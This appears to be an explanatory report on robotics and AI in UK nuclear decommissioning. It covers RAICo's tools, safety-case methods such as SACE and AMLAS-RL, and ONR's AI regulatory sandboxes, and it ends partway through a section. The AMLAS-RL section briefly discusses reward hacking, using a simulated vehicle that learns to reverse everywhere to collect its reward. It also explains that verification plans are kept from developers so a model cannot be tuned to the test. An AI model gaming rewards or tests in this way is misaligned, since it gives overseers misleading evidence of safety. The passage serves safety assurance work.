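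Programmers should now be able to try a new movement on the virtual robot and see whether it hits anything. Sellafield estimates that, at best, this would cut the days they spend in the cell from ten to two. But it first has to decide how to test each program and transfer it securely, because the simulator isn't connected to the site's computer systems. So far the simulator has been useful mainly for training. A users' consortium ought to work this way, with one member providing what another needs, but this match seems to have depended on someone happening to visit the right building.

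### A robot that takes swabs

Sellafield's radiation protection staff take hundreds of swabs a day in contaminated areas. They wipe a surface with a circular paper filter to find out how much radioactive material is on it. RAICo developed a swabbing tool for Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, so that fewer people would have to enter these areas.

The worker moves a hand controller with touch feedback, and software translates the movements into commands for Spot's arm. The tool's shape helps the robot reproduce the curving motion a person makes when swabbing. The worker controls the robot remotely, and no AI decides where or how to wipe.

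*New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, an official account from February 2026, describes the tool's first trial in an area containing radioactive material. Spot inspected a simulated spill, wiped a surface and brought back blue chalk, which stood in for contamination. RAICo had already tested the tool at JET in 2025 without radioactive material. The account concludes that robots could do the task without a loss of accuracy or safety, but it contains no measurements of accuracy or of the radiation dose workers avoided.

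The chalk shows that the robot could reach the surface and pick something up. A better test would compare how much a person and a robot each collect when swabbing matching surfaces. If the robot rubbed too lightly, the surface would seem cleaner than it was, and people might enter without enough protection.

### Software that can change an operator's command

The software from TOIA is now part of what RAICo calls a Digital Twin in-the-loop system. A digital twin is a virtual model of real equipment and its surroundings. The system addresses mistakes people make when steering robot arms, such as hitting a wall or dropping an object. Steering a six-jointed arm takes training and steady concentration, and a mistake with radioactive debris can be hard to clean up.

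Commands normally go straight from the hand controller to the robot. In the new system, they first pass through software that estimates what the operator intends and can alter the commands. For example, it can stop the arm from moving too close to a wall, or keep the gripper closed if the operator tries to let go at the wrong moment. Salivio (2026), in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, reports that three organisations are exploring the system. AWE is interested in the safety features, and UKAEA in more precise control of an arm at its materials laboratory. Nuclear Restoration Services, another NDA company, is considering it for training.

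None of them has reported a measured reduction in errors. Like the driving monitor in the previous section, the software can intervene needlessly or miss a danger. The digital twin can also be out of date, so the software may let the arm hit a piece of debris that has fallen where the twin shows empty space.

The system's effect on safety also depends on how well trained its operators are. Robert Howell, RAICo's control lead, expects it to dramatically reduce the training operators need, and AWE hopes to use robots more widely without a pool of dedicated specialists. More robot work could mean fewer people in hazardous areas, but if sites use less experienced operators, they will also have to cope when the software fails. A useful trial would compare novices using the system with trained operators working both with and without it, and count the software's wrong interventions as well as the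 collisions it prevents.

### Training that sites can write themselves

A third tool lets sites write their own simulator exercises for staff who operate robots. The hazard is again a mistake that people can't easily go in to correct. Software specialists used to build each exercise separately and had to return whenever the work changed, so training could lag behind the real task.

With the new software, staff load a virtual workplace, drag in objects and define what counts as success. One exercise might ask a trainee to pick up a piece of waste with a virtual arm, sort it by type and put it in a tray. The software guides the trainee and records the results. Mitchell (2026) reports in *RAICo software speeds nuclear robot training setup* that RAICo was introducing the software into simulators for UKAEA's materials laboratory and Sellafield's Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, a waste store. Work had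 also begun on adding it to a debris-sorting simulator for Oldbury, a former power station, and to a training tool for four-legged robots that several members use.

This comes closer to pooling than the swabbing tool does, because each improvement to the software can benefit several simulators. Members could also exchange exercises. If an operator at one site nearly dropped a container, colleagues elsewhere could practise the same situation a few weeks later.

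RAICo's project lead, James Boock, says basic training exercises are very quick to set up, while a task such as unscrewing a bolt may need more adjustment. It is still unknown whether the training prevents accidents, and Mitchell's article has no data on whether trainees later make fewer mistakes with real robots. The software already records trainees' performance, so members could find out fairly easily by comparing those records with errors on the job.

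### Do users lead RAICo?

The swabbing trial supports the label "end-user-led", because a Sellafield engineer had the idea of using Spot in emergencies and the site's own remote technology group planned the trial. The NDA, Sellafield and AWE all have hazardous sites to clean up.

UKAEA both uses and supplies robots. It operates them at JET and in its laboratories, and it designs and delivers them for others, including equipment for a large research facility in Sweden. NDA's contract notice lists UKAEA as the supplier. The University of Manchester is also a member and a paid research provider. Two of the five members therefore gain work when RAICo decides to develop something new, even if an ordinary product would do. Their conflict of interest is milder than a robot manufacturer's would be. The other three members are all site operators, so they outnumber the two developers, but whether they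 could outvote them depends on the unpublished agreement.

### Is there one goal?

RAICo says its purpose is to solve shared problems "by accelerating deployment of robotics and AI". In 2023 the partners listed removing people from harm as one of eight benefits, along with cost savings and round-the-clock working. Faster deployment often improves safety, since a robot that arrives a year early spares workers a year of exposure. But speed and safety conflict when a machine is almost ready and someone asks for another three months of tests, which each site's legal duties favour and RAICo's stated purpose does not.

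NDA has a more specific goal, which Sellafield also adopted in a 2023 presentation to suppliers. By 2030 it wants a 50 per cent reduction in decommissioning activities that people carry out in hazardous environments. The goal has a number and a date, as the previous section recommended, but it still needs a starting figure and a definition of an activity, because ten minutes beside a clean glovebox and a day in an air-fed suit should hardly count the same. It is also NDA's goal rather than a shared one. UKAEA's mission is fusion energy, and it wants remote maintenance for power plants that nobody has built yet, so the members share a need for certain tools more than a single outcome.

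Forecasts can't show progress towards the target either. In August 2026 Sellafield and two companies opened a room at Whitehaven where up to ten people can walk through a virtual copy of a site before they work there. World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026) reports that the room is expected to cut the time workers spend in hazardous environments by up to 40 per cent. To check that forecast, Sellafield would have to record the hours workers spend in those environments on similar jobs, with and without preparation in the room.

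NDA has robotics projects both within and outside RAICo. Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste* describes a RAICo trial at Oldbury, led by Nuclear Restoration Services, in which people steer robot arms to handle debris from old fuel elements. World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks* reports that NDA has also committed up to £9.5 million over four years to Auto-SAS, a separate project to sort radioactive waste autonomously at the same site. That is more than its whole RAICo contract. The suppliers AtkinsRéalis and Createc are delivering Auto-SAS, with Sellafield and other NDA companies as collaborators.

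Running both projects may be sensible, since remote control and autonomy are different approaches and the site can compare them. The work would become fragmented if the projects recorded waste, failures or near misses in incompatible ways.

### Why this case says little about competitors

RAICo's members have unusually good reasons to cooperate. Four of the five are public bodies or belong to one, and NDA owns Sellafield, so agreements between those two are partly internal. None of the members loses a customer when another cleans up a site faster. The taxpayer pays most of the bills and gains from any saving, whichever member makes it. We therefore can't infer from RAICo whether rival companies would share designs or admit failures to one another.

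Removing competition doesn't seem to be enough to make organisations pool their work. Sellafield and UKAEA had no commercial reason to hide simulators from each other, yet Sellafield's staff had to see one at Culham before the joint project began. Secondments may help. TEPCO sent 14 people to UKAEA during LongOps, partly to build its own technical skills and learn how to manage research.

Japan may soon offer a useful comparison. TEPCO and the Japanese government plan to launch a consortium for AI robots and drones at Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors contain 880 tons of debris, according to Ida (2026), in *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup*, first published by Nikkei Asia on 30 August. A consortium for one plant could set a much narrower goal than RAICo's, such as removing a stated amount of debris within a radiation limit for workers. It would have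 less need to make tools that suit several owners, but also fewer chances to test whether its tools work for others. TEPCO is an end user, but because the government is a co-founder, the consortium will be user-led only if TEPCO can set the consortium's priorities.

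## How is a reusable safety case for an AI-controlled robot built?

Most of RAICo's tools leave decisions to a person. To learn what a site would have to prove before AI could make those decisions, RAICo engineers, two University of York researchers and a colleague from the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis began a trial safety case for a robotic glovebox. Mulvana and colleagues hoped it would become a template for later robots.

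The trial drew on two methods from York. Engineers use SACE to argue that an autonomous system as a whole is safe, and AMLAS to argue the same for any part that uses machine learning.

### Real hardware with hypothetical AI

RAICo had already built the hardware, a modified glovebox with two robot arms for testing remote work on samples. The team then imagined adding AI to it. Wide-angle cameras on the glovebox and a close-up camera at the end of an arm would locate a radioactive sample, and software would decide how to take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. This was plausible because RAICo already had a vision system that could recognise objects from a nuclear workplace, and used it in research to pick things up and put them down.

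The safety engineers could analyse the parts list and mechanical failures of real hardware. Because the AI was hypothetical, their mistakes could not hurt anyone. But the set-up was easier than a decommissioning site would be, because the glovebox would handle only low-radioactivity samples and the team could control the size and shape of the objects in it.

The team compared SACE with UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, and with general guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network. They wanted a method that covered the whole development of the autonomous parts, was not specific to one industry, and fitted the safety work that nuclear organisations already do. They chose SACE, which had already been used in medicine, aerospace and the car industry. Two of the study's six authors, Richard Hawkins and Matt Osborne, had helped to write SACE, so the team's choice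 is weak evidence that SACE is better than the alternatives, while the team's criticisms of it are more credible.

### The eight stages of SACE

In the current edition, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages:

1. Operating context: engineers define what the system may do on its own, where, and in what situations.
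2. Hazardous scenarios: they work out which of its decisions could lead to harm.
3. Safe operating concept: they write requirements for the behaviour of the whole system.
4. Safety requirements: they divide those requirements among the parts, such as the cameras and the software.
5. Design: they justify the main design choices.
6. Hazardous failures: they look for ways in which the chosen parts could go wrong.
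7. Operation out of context: they show that the system stays safe when conditions fall outside those in stage 1.
8. Verification: they collect evidence that the system meets its requirements.

Engineers return to earlier stages whenever they find something new in a later one. In each stage, they also complete one part of the written argument by filling in the blanks in a pattern. The pattern for the whole case starts with the claim that a named system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It then splits this into one claim about safety within the intended operating context and another about safety outside it.

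SACE is used alongside ordinary safety engineering, which deals with hazards such as a broken cable. SACE covers only the period before the system goes into service, so a site needs other methods for maintenance and later changes. It also deals with only one autonomous system at a time. The glovebox team likewise postponed the question of two arms working together.

### Describing where the robot will work

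The team began with the operating domain, the conditions in which the robot is meant to work and for which its safety has been argued. These conditions are unusually easy to manage in a sealed glovebox because the site controls the pressure, humidity and lighting inside. A delivery robot on a city street would face far more varied conditions.

The description still has to be detailed enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "doors" as something it will encounter, but don't mention that some doors are translucent. A laser sensor may not detect those. Gloveboxes have windows, so a site would need to describe transparent surfaces and reflections too. But if the description is too detailed, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

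Next, the team defined the robot's autonomous capabilities and its operating scenarios, such as travelling to a destination or grasping an object. A small change to the domain, the capabilities or the scenarios could force them to redo the other two. They recorded every change and the reason for it, and used the record as evidence when they validated the results.

The team left equipment failures out of the scenarios because a conventional failure analysis would cover them. They also left out events such as the robot hitting an object, because these are outcomes of decisions and the team would identify them in the second stage.

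### One hazard, from the decision to the requirement

A mounting frame holds the robot arm in place. Suppose the arm is carrying an object and the frame lies in its path. The engineers compare the true state of the glovebox with the state that the software has registered, which SACE calls the system's "belief state". They then list what the arm could do in each case. Hawkins and colleagues work through a similar example with a mobile robot and an obstacle, and the same analysis for the arm would look like this:

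| Is the frame in the path? | Has the software registered it? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continue more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | No collision |
| Yes | No | Continue | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | Needless delay |
| No | No | Continue | No collision |

The arm can hit the frame even when the software has detected it correctly, because the software may still choose the wrong action. Better cameras would help only where the software has missed the frame. A conventional failure analysis could overlook a wrong choice of action, since every component may be working as its maker intended.

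SACE describes every hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision it takes. Here, the arm is moving with an object, the frame is in its path, and the arm continues. The description omits whether the software had registered the frame, because Hawkins and colleagues treat an incorrect belief as a possible cause of the hazard.

Mulvana and colleagues concluded that the collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox's containment. They rated each outcome by severity because the analysis produced a large number, many of them merely inconvenient. The glovebox could harm people in three ways: cuts, indirect exposure to radiation, and direct exposure if the whole system failed.

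They used this hazard to write a requirement for the third stage, that the arm "shall maintain safe separation from the Robot Arm Mounting Frame" while travelling. The requirement doesn't specify a camera, motor or program, so the designers can choose how the arm will comply.

The safety case still needs to specify how much separation is safe. In an invented example, an arm moves at 25 centimetres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then needs 3 centimetres to stop. It travels 5 centimetres before it reacts. If its measured position may be wrong by 2 centimetres, it needs at least 10 centimetres of clearance. Somebody has to check each of these assumed figures on the real arm, with the heaviest permitted load.

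In the fourth stage, the engineers would divide the requirement among the parts. Mulvana and colleagues suggest that the engineers could assign some of it to the machine-vision system, which they would then assess with AMLAS. Because the frame doesn't move, the engineers could also program its position into the controller and bar the arm from the space around it.

The object in the gripper makes this harder, because a long piece of pipe can hit the frame even when the arm stays clear of it. The engineers could enlarge the forbidden space to allow for the longest permitted object, and write that length into the operating domain. Otherwise the vision system has to measure each object, and the safety case has to account for its errors.

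### What the glovebox team learned

The full analysis was too large for the project, so the team narrowed it to four tasks: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample, and classifying objects. The first two occur within many other tasks, so their analysis also applies to parts of those tasks. The team did not examine some hazards, including those of passing items out of the glovebox. It knew that step was hazardous but judged that current technology could not do it autonomously.

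When the study appeared, the project was about 40 per cent complete. The team had finished the first two stages and begun the third. They estimated that an AI safety case takes at least as much effort as the conventional safety case it accompanies, so a site would probably spend about twice as much time on safety at first. They expected this to fall as staff gained experience.

They found that fixed automation could easily replace an autonomous decision in many cases. A programmed sequence is much easier to check, and they warned that adding AI could make a sound system less safe. A site could therefore save more by removing unnecessary AI than by borrowing a template for it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of UKAEA slides by Hume (2024), recommends that where safety depends most directly on AI, sites avoid the kinds that are hardest to assess under existing standards.

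The team also concluded that engineers cannot apply SACE once they have chosen the hardware, because the analysis should shape the design and may even rule it out. Yet their own hardware was fixed from the start, and they acknowledged that few nuclear robots would be designed from scratch. They also suggested that considering known hardware earlier could reduce the number of scenarios to analyse. These findings are in tension, and most end users will face the same difficulty because they buy standard arms from a catalogue. A sensible compromise would be to complete a first analysis before ordering, using the specifications of the available arms.

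The case depends on the list of hazards, but the team had no systematic way to show that the list was complete and relied on peer review. The 2026 edition of SACE recommends review by an independent, qualified person, or extra analysis such as simulation. Both can find omissions, but neither can prove that none remain. A simulator, for example, can only reproduce conditions that somebody thought to include.

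A consortium may help here, because engineers from another site have seen different gloveboxes and accidents and have less reason to defend the original list. Mulvana and colleagues proposed a panel of independent assessors drawn from customers and regulators, which could do this work at every stage.

It isn't clear that anyone finished the glovebox case. In November 2024, Hume still presented it as a "first of a kind" safety case in development. RAICo does not appear to have published a completed version, or the template and comparison with current regulations that the team had promised. Others can use the partial safety case, which includes an unusually frank account of the difficulties.

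### How AMLAS deals with the learned part

The glovebox vision system would have learned from labelled examples, and AMLAS was designed for this kind of machine learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS, which a detector for sharp objects can illustrate.

In the first stage, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the detector, such as a requirement that the arm must not press a sharp object against a glove. They then restate that requirement in terms a developer can test, such as the maximum share of blades the detector may miss at a given distance.

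The third stage deals with data. Under AMLAS, the images should be relevant (taken with the cameras that the site will use), accurate (correctly labelled), balanced (with enough of each kind of object) and complete (covering the whole operating domain, including dim light and dirty lenses). These properties matter because the data takes the place of a written specification. If no training image shows a blade half hidden by a cloth, the developers have not specified what the detector should do in that case.

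The developers train the model in the fourth stage. In the fifth, engineers check it on inputs that were not in the training data. In the last stage, they put it into the whole system and check that it still meets the original requirements. For example, a detector might pass tests on stored images but respond too slowly for a moving arm.

If the detector fails, the engineers return to an earlier stage. They may need more images of half-hidden blades, or a requirement that defines "half hidden" properly.

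Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional models that finish learning before they go into use, rather than for generative AI such as large language models. It also did not fit reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error.

### The AID project's robot arm

RAICo paid York to work on that gap. York's study of a glovebox arm, Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning (AID), began in 2024. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes early demonstrations in which the arm identified, picked up and moved different objects.

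The researchers started with a functional failure analysis, asking how each function of the arm could fail, what would follow and how serious that would be. They then examined the learned controller with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers apply a list of guidewords to each part of a system. Applying "late" to a gripper command, for example, they might consider what happens if the gripper opens after the arm has moved on.

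The researchers used these analyses to write the top-level safety requirements. According to *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025), the arm must classify objects correctly, put them in the right place, handle them safely and complete its tasks reliably. It must also preserve the glovebox and the arrangement of its contents. They linked each requirement to the severity of the harm that violating it could cause.

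The safety case also depends on the assumptions that objects are already disentangled when the arm reaches them, that the system cannot rely on a person to correct it or on sensors outside its boundary, and that the autonomous system is solely responsible for safety. Another site would need to check all three.

The last two are cautious, because engineers cannot then assume that a watchful worker will press the stop button in time. The first makes the task easier than it may be in practice, because old gloveboxes may well contain tangled cables and tools. If a person has to reach in to separate them, the robot has not removed the hazard.

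York built a physical test cell that roughly matched equipment at RAICo's laboratory. It had an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper, a 3D camera on either side, and 3D-printed objects that stood in for fuel pellets. The researchers also made a mock glass wall to study how it could confuse the cameras.

### Why the simulator needs its own evidence

A reinforcement-learning program may need a vast number of attempts to learn useful behaviour. Making them all on a real robot arm would take too long and could damage the equipment, so the researchers copied the test cell in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and trained the program there.

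This means errors in the simulator can become errors in the robot's behaviour. If the simulated pellets are slightly less slippery than real ones, the program may learn a grip that works every time in the simulator but drops pellets in the glovebox. More tests in the same simulator would not reveal the problem. Imrie and Stefanakos therefore want the safety case to include evidence for the choice of simulator and the way engineers set it up, covering the accuracy of its physics and its similarity to the physical workplace.

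Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to deal with this in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their version, AMLAS-RL, applies the four properties of good data to the simulator and the training. The simulator has to reproduce real movement accurately, cover the whole operating domain, and supply inputs like those of the real sensors. The training has to expose the program to a suitable range of situations.

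Plans replace the fixed datasets of ordinary AMLAS. The developers write one plan for training and another for their own tests, and an independent team writes a third for verification. The developers may not see the verification plan while they are building the model, which makes it harder for them to tune the model to the test, deliberately or not.

The developers also have to record the reward function, the formula for the program's score. Imrie and colleagues illustrate reward hacking, or scoring well in an unintended way, with a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. It arrives and receives the reward, but reversing might damage the goods, depending on how it carries them. A good score therefore cannot count as evidence of safety, so the verification team has to measure the dangerous behaviour directly.

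Such problems may develop over many steps, so the record of errors also has to cover sequences of actions. If the log shows which action led to a crash, engineers can add a shield, a program that replaces a dangerous action with a predefined safe one.

### A worked example that failed

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated AMLAS-RL on a simulated vehicle instead of the glovebox arm. The vehicle had to reach a randomly placed destination before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The developers trained the vehicle and tested it in 1,000 random trials. The verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

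| Measure | Target | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three targets until the verification team chose difficult starting positions. It then missed two of them, and the researchers recommended returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. Random trials would seldom have started from such positions, which is a good argument for keeping the verification plan from the developers.

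The successful results are weaker evidence than they look. If the true success rate were 60 per cent, a team would see 602 or more successes in 1,000 trials nearly half the time. The developers would have needed about 626 successes to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was higher than 60 per cent. The failure is also inconclusive, because a vehicle with a true rate of 60 per cent would score 57.6 per cent or lower in about a quarter of 250-trial tests.

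The comparison for unsafe zones has a different flaw: the requirement limits the time the vehicle may spend in them on each mission, but the test results are averaged over all missions. The average could be about 16 steps even if the vehicle spent well over 20 steps in unsafe zones on many missions. A team following the method should report how often the vehicle exceeded the limit.

The paper also contains errors in two formulas. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The formula for verifying that the vehicle reaches its destination contains the code for a collision, so it would require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 per cent of missions. The researchers presumably used the correct versions, since the trained vehicle seldom crashed, but a site that copied the printed formulas without checking them could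 build both errors into its own safety case.

The researchers planned to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation. The hardest step in AMLAS-RL is showing that behaviour learned in a simulator remains safe in the real world, and no published work has yet demonstrated this.

### Questions the AID workshop left open

York invited people from industry, universities and regulators to a workshop on the project, where Erwin Lopez of RAICo's Whitehaven laboratory and Andrew White of ONR gave talks. Imrie and Stefanakos report that the participants identified challenges common across the sector, broadly agreed that progress would need coordinated work, and were interested in demonstrators covering the whole process.

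Interest in a full demonstrator is understandable because the existing work leaves several practical questions open. It does not establish how closely a simulator must match a real glovebox before its results count as evidence, or how much checking is enough before a site can treat its list of hazards as complete. It also does not settle who decides what level of risk is acceptable for an autonomous machine.

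Testing to the point of failure could help with the first two. At a separate NDA meeting, Calum Imrie called destructive testing invaluable because the data helps researchers show that they understand how a system behaves. He and Stefanakos argue that too little testing could cost more in the long term if it leads to a large investment in a system that proves to be of little use. Consortium members who plan to use the same arm could share the cost of testing one to destruction.

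### What the BIG framework adds

SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so engineers have to take a definition from elsewhere, and Hawkins and colleagues describe how hard it can be to find one. When the Law Commission asked the British public how safe a self-driving car should be, it offered three comparisons with human drivers, and none won a majority. British nuclear sites have the ALARP test, but they have to apply it to risks that fall on different people. For example, a robot arm might reduce the radiation dose of glovebox workers but increase that of the technicians who repair it.

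In *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, Hawkins and McDermid (2026) present York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) framework as a way to combine ethics, whole-system safety engineering and AI assurance in a single safety case. Their examples include autonomous factory vehicles and humanoid robots. According to the University of York, SACE and AMLAS are still used within the framework.

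Under BIG, the glovebox case would presumably have to explain why it was fair to move some of the dose from one group of workers to another. Mulvana and colleagues had already suggested making responsible innovation a key part of the safety argument. They also found that winning acceptance for an autonomous system through openness and education deserved as much weight as the safety case.

BIG also covers more kinds of AI than AMLAS. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) applies it both to narrow systems and to general-purpose ones built on frontier models, which AMLAS was not mainly designed for. If a site wanted a general-purpose model to plan its glovebox arm's work, it could use BIG to outline the safety argument but would still need evidence about how the model behaves.

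The drawback is the amount of work. A complete SACE case was already too large for the glovebox team, and BIG adds ethical and social questions. A site could probably keep the work manageable by starting with one simple task and a modest risk. The ethical part is also likely to be among the hardest to reuse, since workers and neighbours at different sites may reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking.

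### What another site can reuse

Paterson and colleagues see reuse as a way to save effort and spread good practice, but warn that an argument used in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Their solution is the pattern with blanks, which preserves the structure of an argument and makes engineers supply the facts again. The methods and the glovebox study together suggest the following division:

| Part of the case | What a second site can reuse | What it has to redo |
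|---|---|---|
| Argument | Claims, structure and types of evidence | Every site-specific entry, and the evidence for it |
| Operating domain | The list of features to describe | Its own layout, lighting, objects and limits |
| Hazards | The first site's list, as a starting point | The decision analysis, plus hazards from nearby work |
| Requirements | The wording | Distances, speeds and the reasons for them |
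| Learned model | The training plan and perhaps the model | Tests with its own cameras and objects, and often new data |
| Simulator | The software and the model of the arm | The model of the glovebox, and proof that it matches |

If a second site hangs its arm from the roof of the glovebox, the hazard involving the mounting frame may disappear, or the frame may now be above the arm, where the cameras don't point. The original requirement would sound equally reasonable in either case, so only a new analysis would show whether it still protected anyone.

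Engineers who borrow a long, professional hazard list may check each item carefully and never ask what is missing. They could reduce this risk by writing their own list before reading the borrowed one, then comparing the two. Both sites could then learn from any hazard that appeared on only one list.

Reusing the template at a new site would save less effort than the word "template" suggests. Mulvana and colleagues found that much of the effort goes into the first three stages, where engineers describe the workplace, analyse decisions and write requirements. These stages also depend most on the site. The team expected the remaining tasks to take comparatively little effort, but those tasks were in the same glovebox.

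Members of a consortium could save more by agreeing on the same arm, cameras and layout before they buy anything, because much of one site's analysis would then hold at the next. They could do this for new gloveboxes in which robots process samples or sort waste, but not for the old ones they have to dismantle, which already differ in shape and contents. The new gloveboxes are probably the best place to try out a shared safety case.

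## How do operators and regulators settle what counts as good practice?

A reusable safety case saves effort only if regulators accept the kind of argument it uses. In Britain, that depends largely on good practice, meaning methods that regulators and industry recognise as normally sufficient to meet a legal duty. Nuclear law lets each site choose its own methods, so inspectors often compare them with good practice. Inspectors have little to compare AI methods with. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes good practice for AI as still emerging and not yet validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny.

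Sites hesitate to use a method that isn't yet recognised as good practice, but a method gains that recognition after sites have used it and regulators have examined the results. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* reports complaints from the nuclear industry that it can be hard to work out what the law requires and to prove compliance, and that this uncertainty can add cost and delay. According to ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), a bid for government money, managers can't predict how approval of a new technology will go, so they choose a conventional one to protect the project's schedule, even when there is no safety reason to. ONR has also warned that preconceived ideas about what a regulator will accept can make people overly conservative.

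A regulatory sandbox spreads the cost of going first, because several sites and regulators work through an example before anyone applies for permission.

### The 2023 pilot

ONR ran its first AI sandbox with the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste and discharges in England. A government grant of £170,950 helped pay for it, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023). An industry forum on control systems paid Adelard, a safety consultancy within NCC Group, to write mock safety cases for discussion.

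ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes how a panel of experts chose the pilot's subjects. The panel decided early that it would learn more from specific uses than from AI in general. Its members brought examples, scored them and picked two. In one, AI would help inspectors find defects in a plant's structures, either by recommending places to inspect or, with more authority, by ruling some out. The other was a robotic glovebox.

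At a "sprint" workshop for each application, participants challenged the description of the problem and chose four topics for later "deep dives". The glovebox proposal originally used AI to optimise the robot's movements, which the group found too vague and too easy. They replaced it with a box for processing highly radioactive material. In one version, a person would steer the arms while AI used force feedback to prevent collisions. In the other, AI would do the whole job while a person supervised from a distance.

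### What the pilot concluded about gloveboxes

The group did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI component's reliability, and feared that trying would encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure could be serious, they advised sites to assume for now that the AI will fail. Suppose engineers believe that their software would drive a robot arm into the glovebox wall only once in 10,000 hours. Under this advice, they could not rely on that figure and would have to show that something else would protect people when the arm hits the wall.

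The group therefore considered the containment the most important thing to change. They proposed replacing the ordinary glovebox with one built to withstand any force a faulty arm might apply. A site could also limit the arm's strength or arrange the equipment so the arm can't reach the walls. Simple software without AI could check each movement. RAICo's glovebox study describes a risk that a collision with the mounting frame might breach the box. Strong enough containment would remove most of that danger whatever the AI did, but it suits new gloveboxes better than old ones awaiting demolition.

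The group also recommended locking the algorithm before use and controlling any later modification. It thought a system that kept learning could serve as an aid with no safety role, but that a site would probably be unable to justify it for anything more. Continuous learning is also hard to reconcile with site licences, which require control over modifications and operating instructions.

A locked model can still become less safe as motors age and lighting varies. The group wanted sites to monitor for this drift and suggested moving some acceptance tests from the supplier's factory to the site. If the AI encountered an undefined fault, the system should enter a safe state and give the operator enough time to decide what to do.

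These conclusions make pooled operating hours weaker evidence about the AI itself, but the group thought long industrial use might support modest reliability claims for a robot as a whole.

### The 2025–26 sandbox

The second project ran from 4 September 2025 to 31 March 2026. ONR (2025) reports a grant of £261,028 and counts ten partners, apparently including itself. Four were regulators: ONR, the Environment Agency, the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers most British workplaces. Four were dutyholders: Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. The other two, the testing company TÜV SÜD and the University of York, supplied expertise.

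For each use case, the partners held two-hour online technical workshops, then half-day sprints, then one-day deep dives in person. They first heard how the car industry assures machine learning, with York's AMLAS method as the example.

The first use case was reading X-ray images of welds, where a missed flaw could lead to a radioactive leak. The second was characterising nuclear waste, which involved two quite different tasks. All the models would learn from labelled images and stop learning before use.

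| Task | What the AI would do | What else would check the result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weld images | Clear sound welds, and sort flaws into acceptable and actionable | A radiographer reviews every actionable flaw but only samples the cleared images | 90% probability of detecting actionable flaws, with 95% confidence |
| Measuring sludge | Judge from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is, and advise how far to fill a container | Qualified staff make the decision | Correct for at least two drops in every set of three |
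| Sorting solid waste | Recognise particular items by sight | A gamma detector without AI checks the items it picks out | No waste in the wrong category, as with manual sorting now |

The industry has financial reasons to want these systems. ONR's report gives estimated savings of about £20 million for the weld reader on a typical new power station, £100 million to £500 million for the sludge system, and more than £400 million for waste sorting.

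### Testing the applications against three claims

The partners organised their discussion around a mock assurance case, with a structure that Adelard had used in the pilot. The case's three claims were that the system's requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them.

The sludge target shows why the first claim needs attention. If the model judged each drop correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would be right about at least two drops in roughly 90 per cent of sets. The target is unclear about whether that would be enough or whether the model must succeed with every set. Camera images of drops from one batch may also be misleading in the same way, so the errors may not be independent. ONR describes the target as preliminary, and the developers had not yet created the training data.

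The weld target is better defined because it is the industry's existing standard. A model would meet the target by finding all 29 flaws in a test of 29, since a model with a true detection rate of 90 per cent would do that well less than 5 per cent of the time. A model that missed one flaw would have to find the other 45 in a test of 46. Tests of this size are feasible even though real flaws are scarce, but they need to include every important type and size of flaw.

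The test would still leave a gap, because the developers were training and testing their models only on images of flaws, which cannot directly show how often the AI would raise a false alarm about a sound weld. ONR notes that false alarms cause extra work while missed flaws create a safety risk, so a site has to balance the two when it writes the requirements. A radiographer who checks only a sample of the images the AI cleared would also fail to find most of the flaws it missed.

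For waste sorting, the model detected only about 80 per cent of the items it was meant to find. The gamma detector can catch items the model picked out wrongly, but apparently not those it missed. The site loses money if missed items stay with the more radioactive waste, and fails to meet its own target if they go into the less radioactive waste. The safety case therefore depends on what happens to missed items, which has little to do with how the model works.

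The third claim covers the years after installation. ONR concluded that not every change requires complete revalidation, but that a site should define how it will decide which changes do.

### Why specific cases helped

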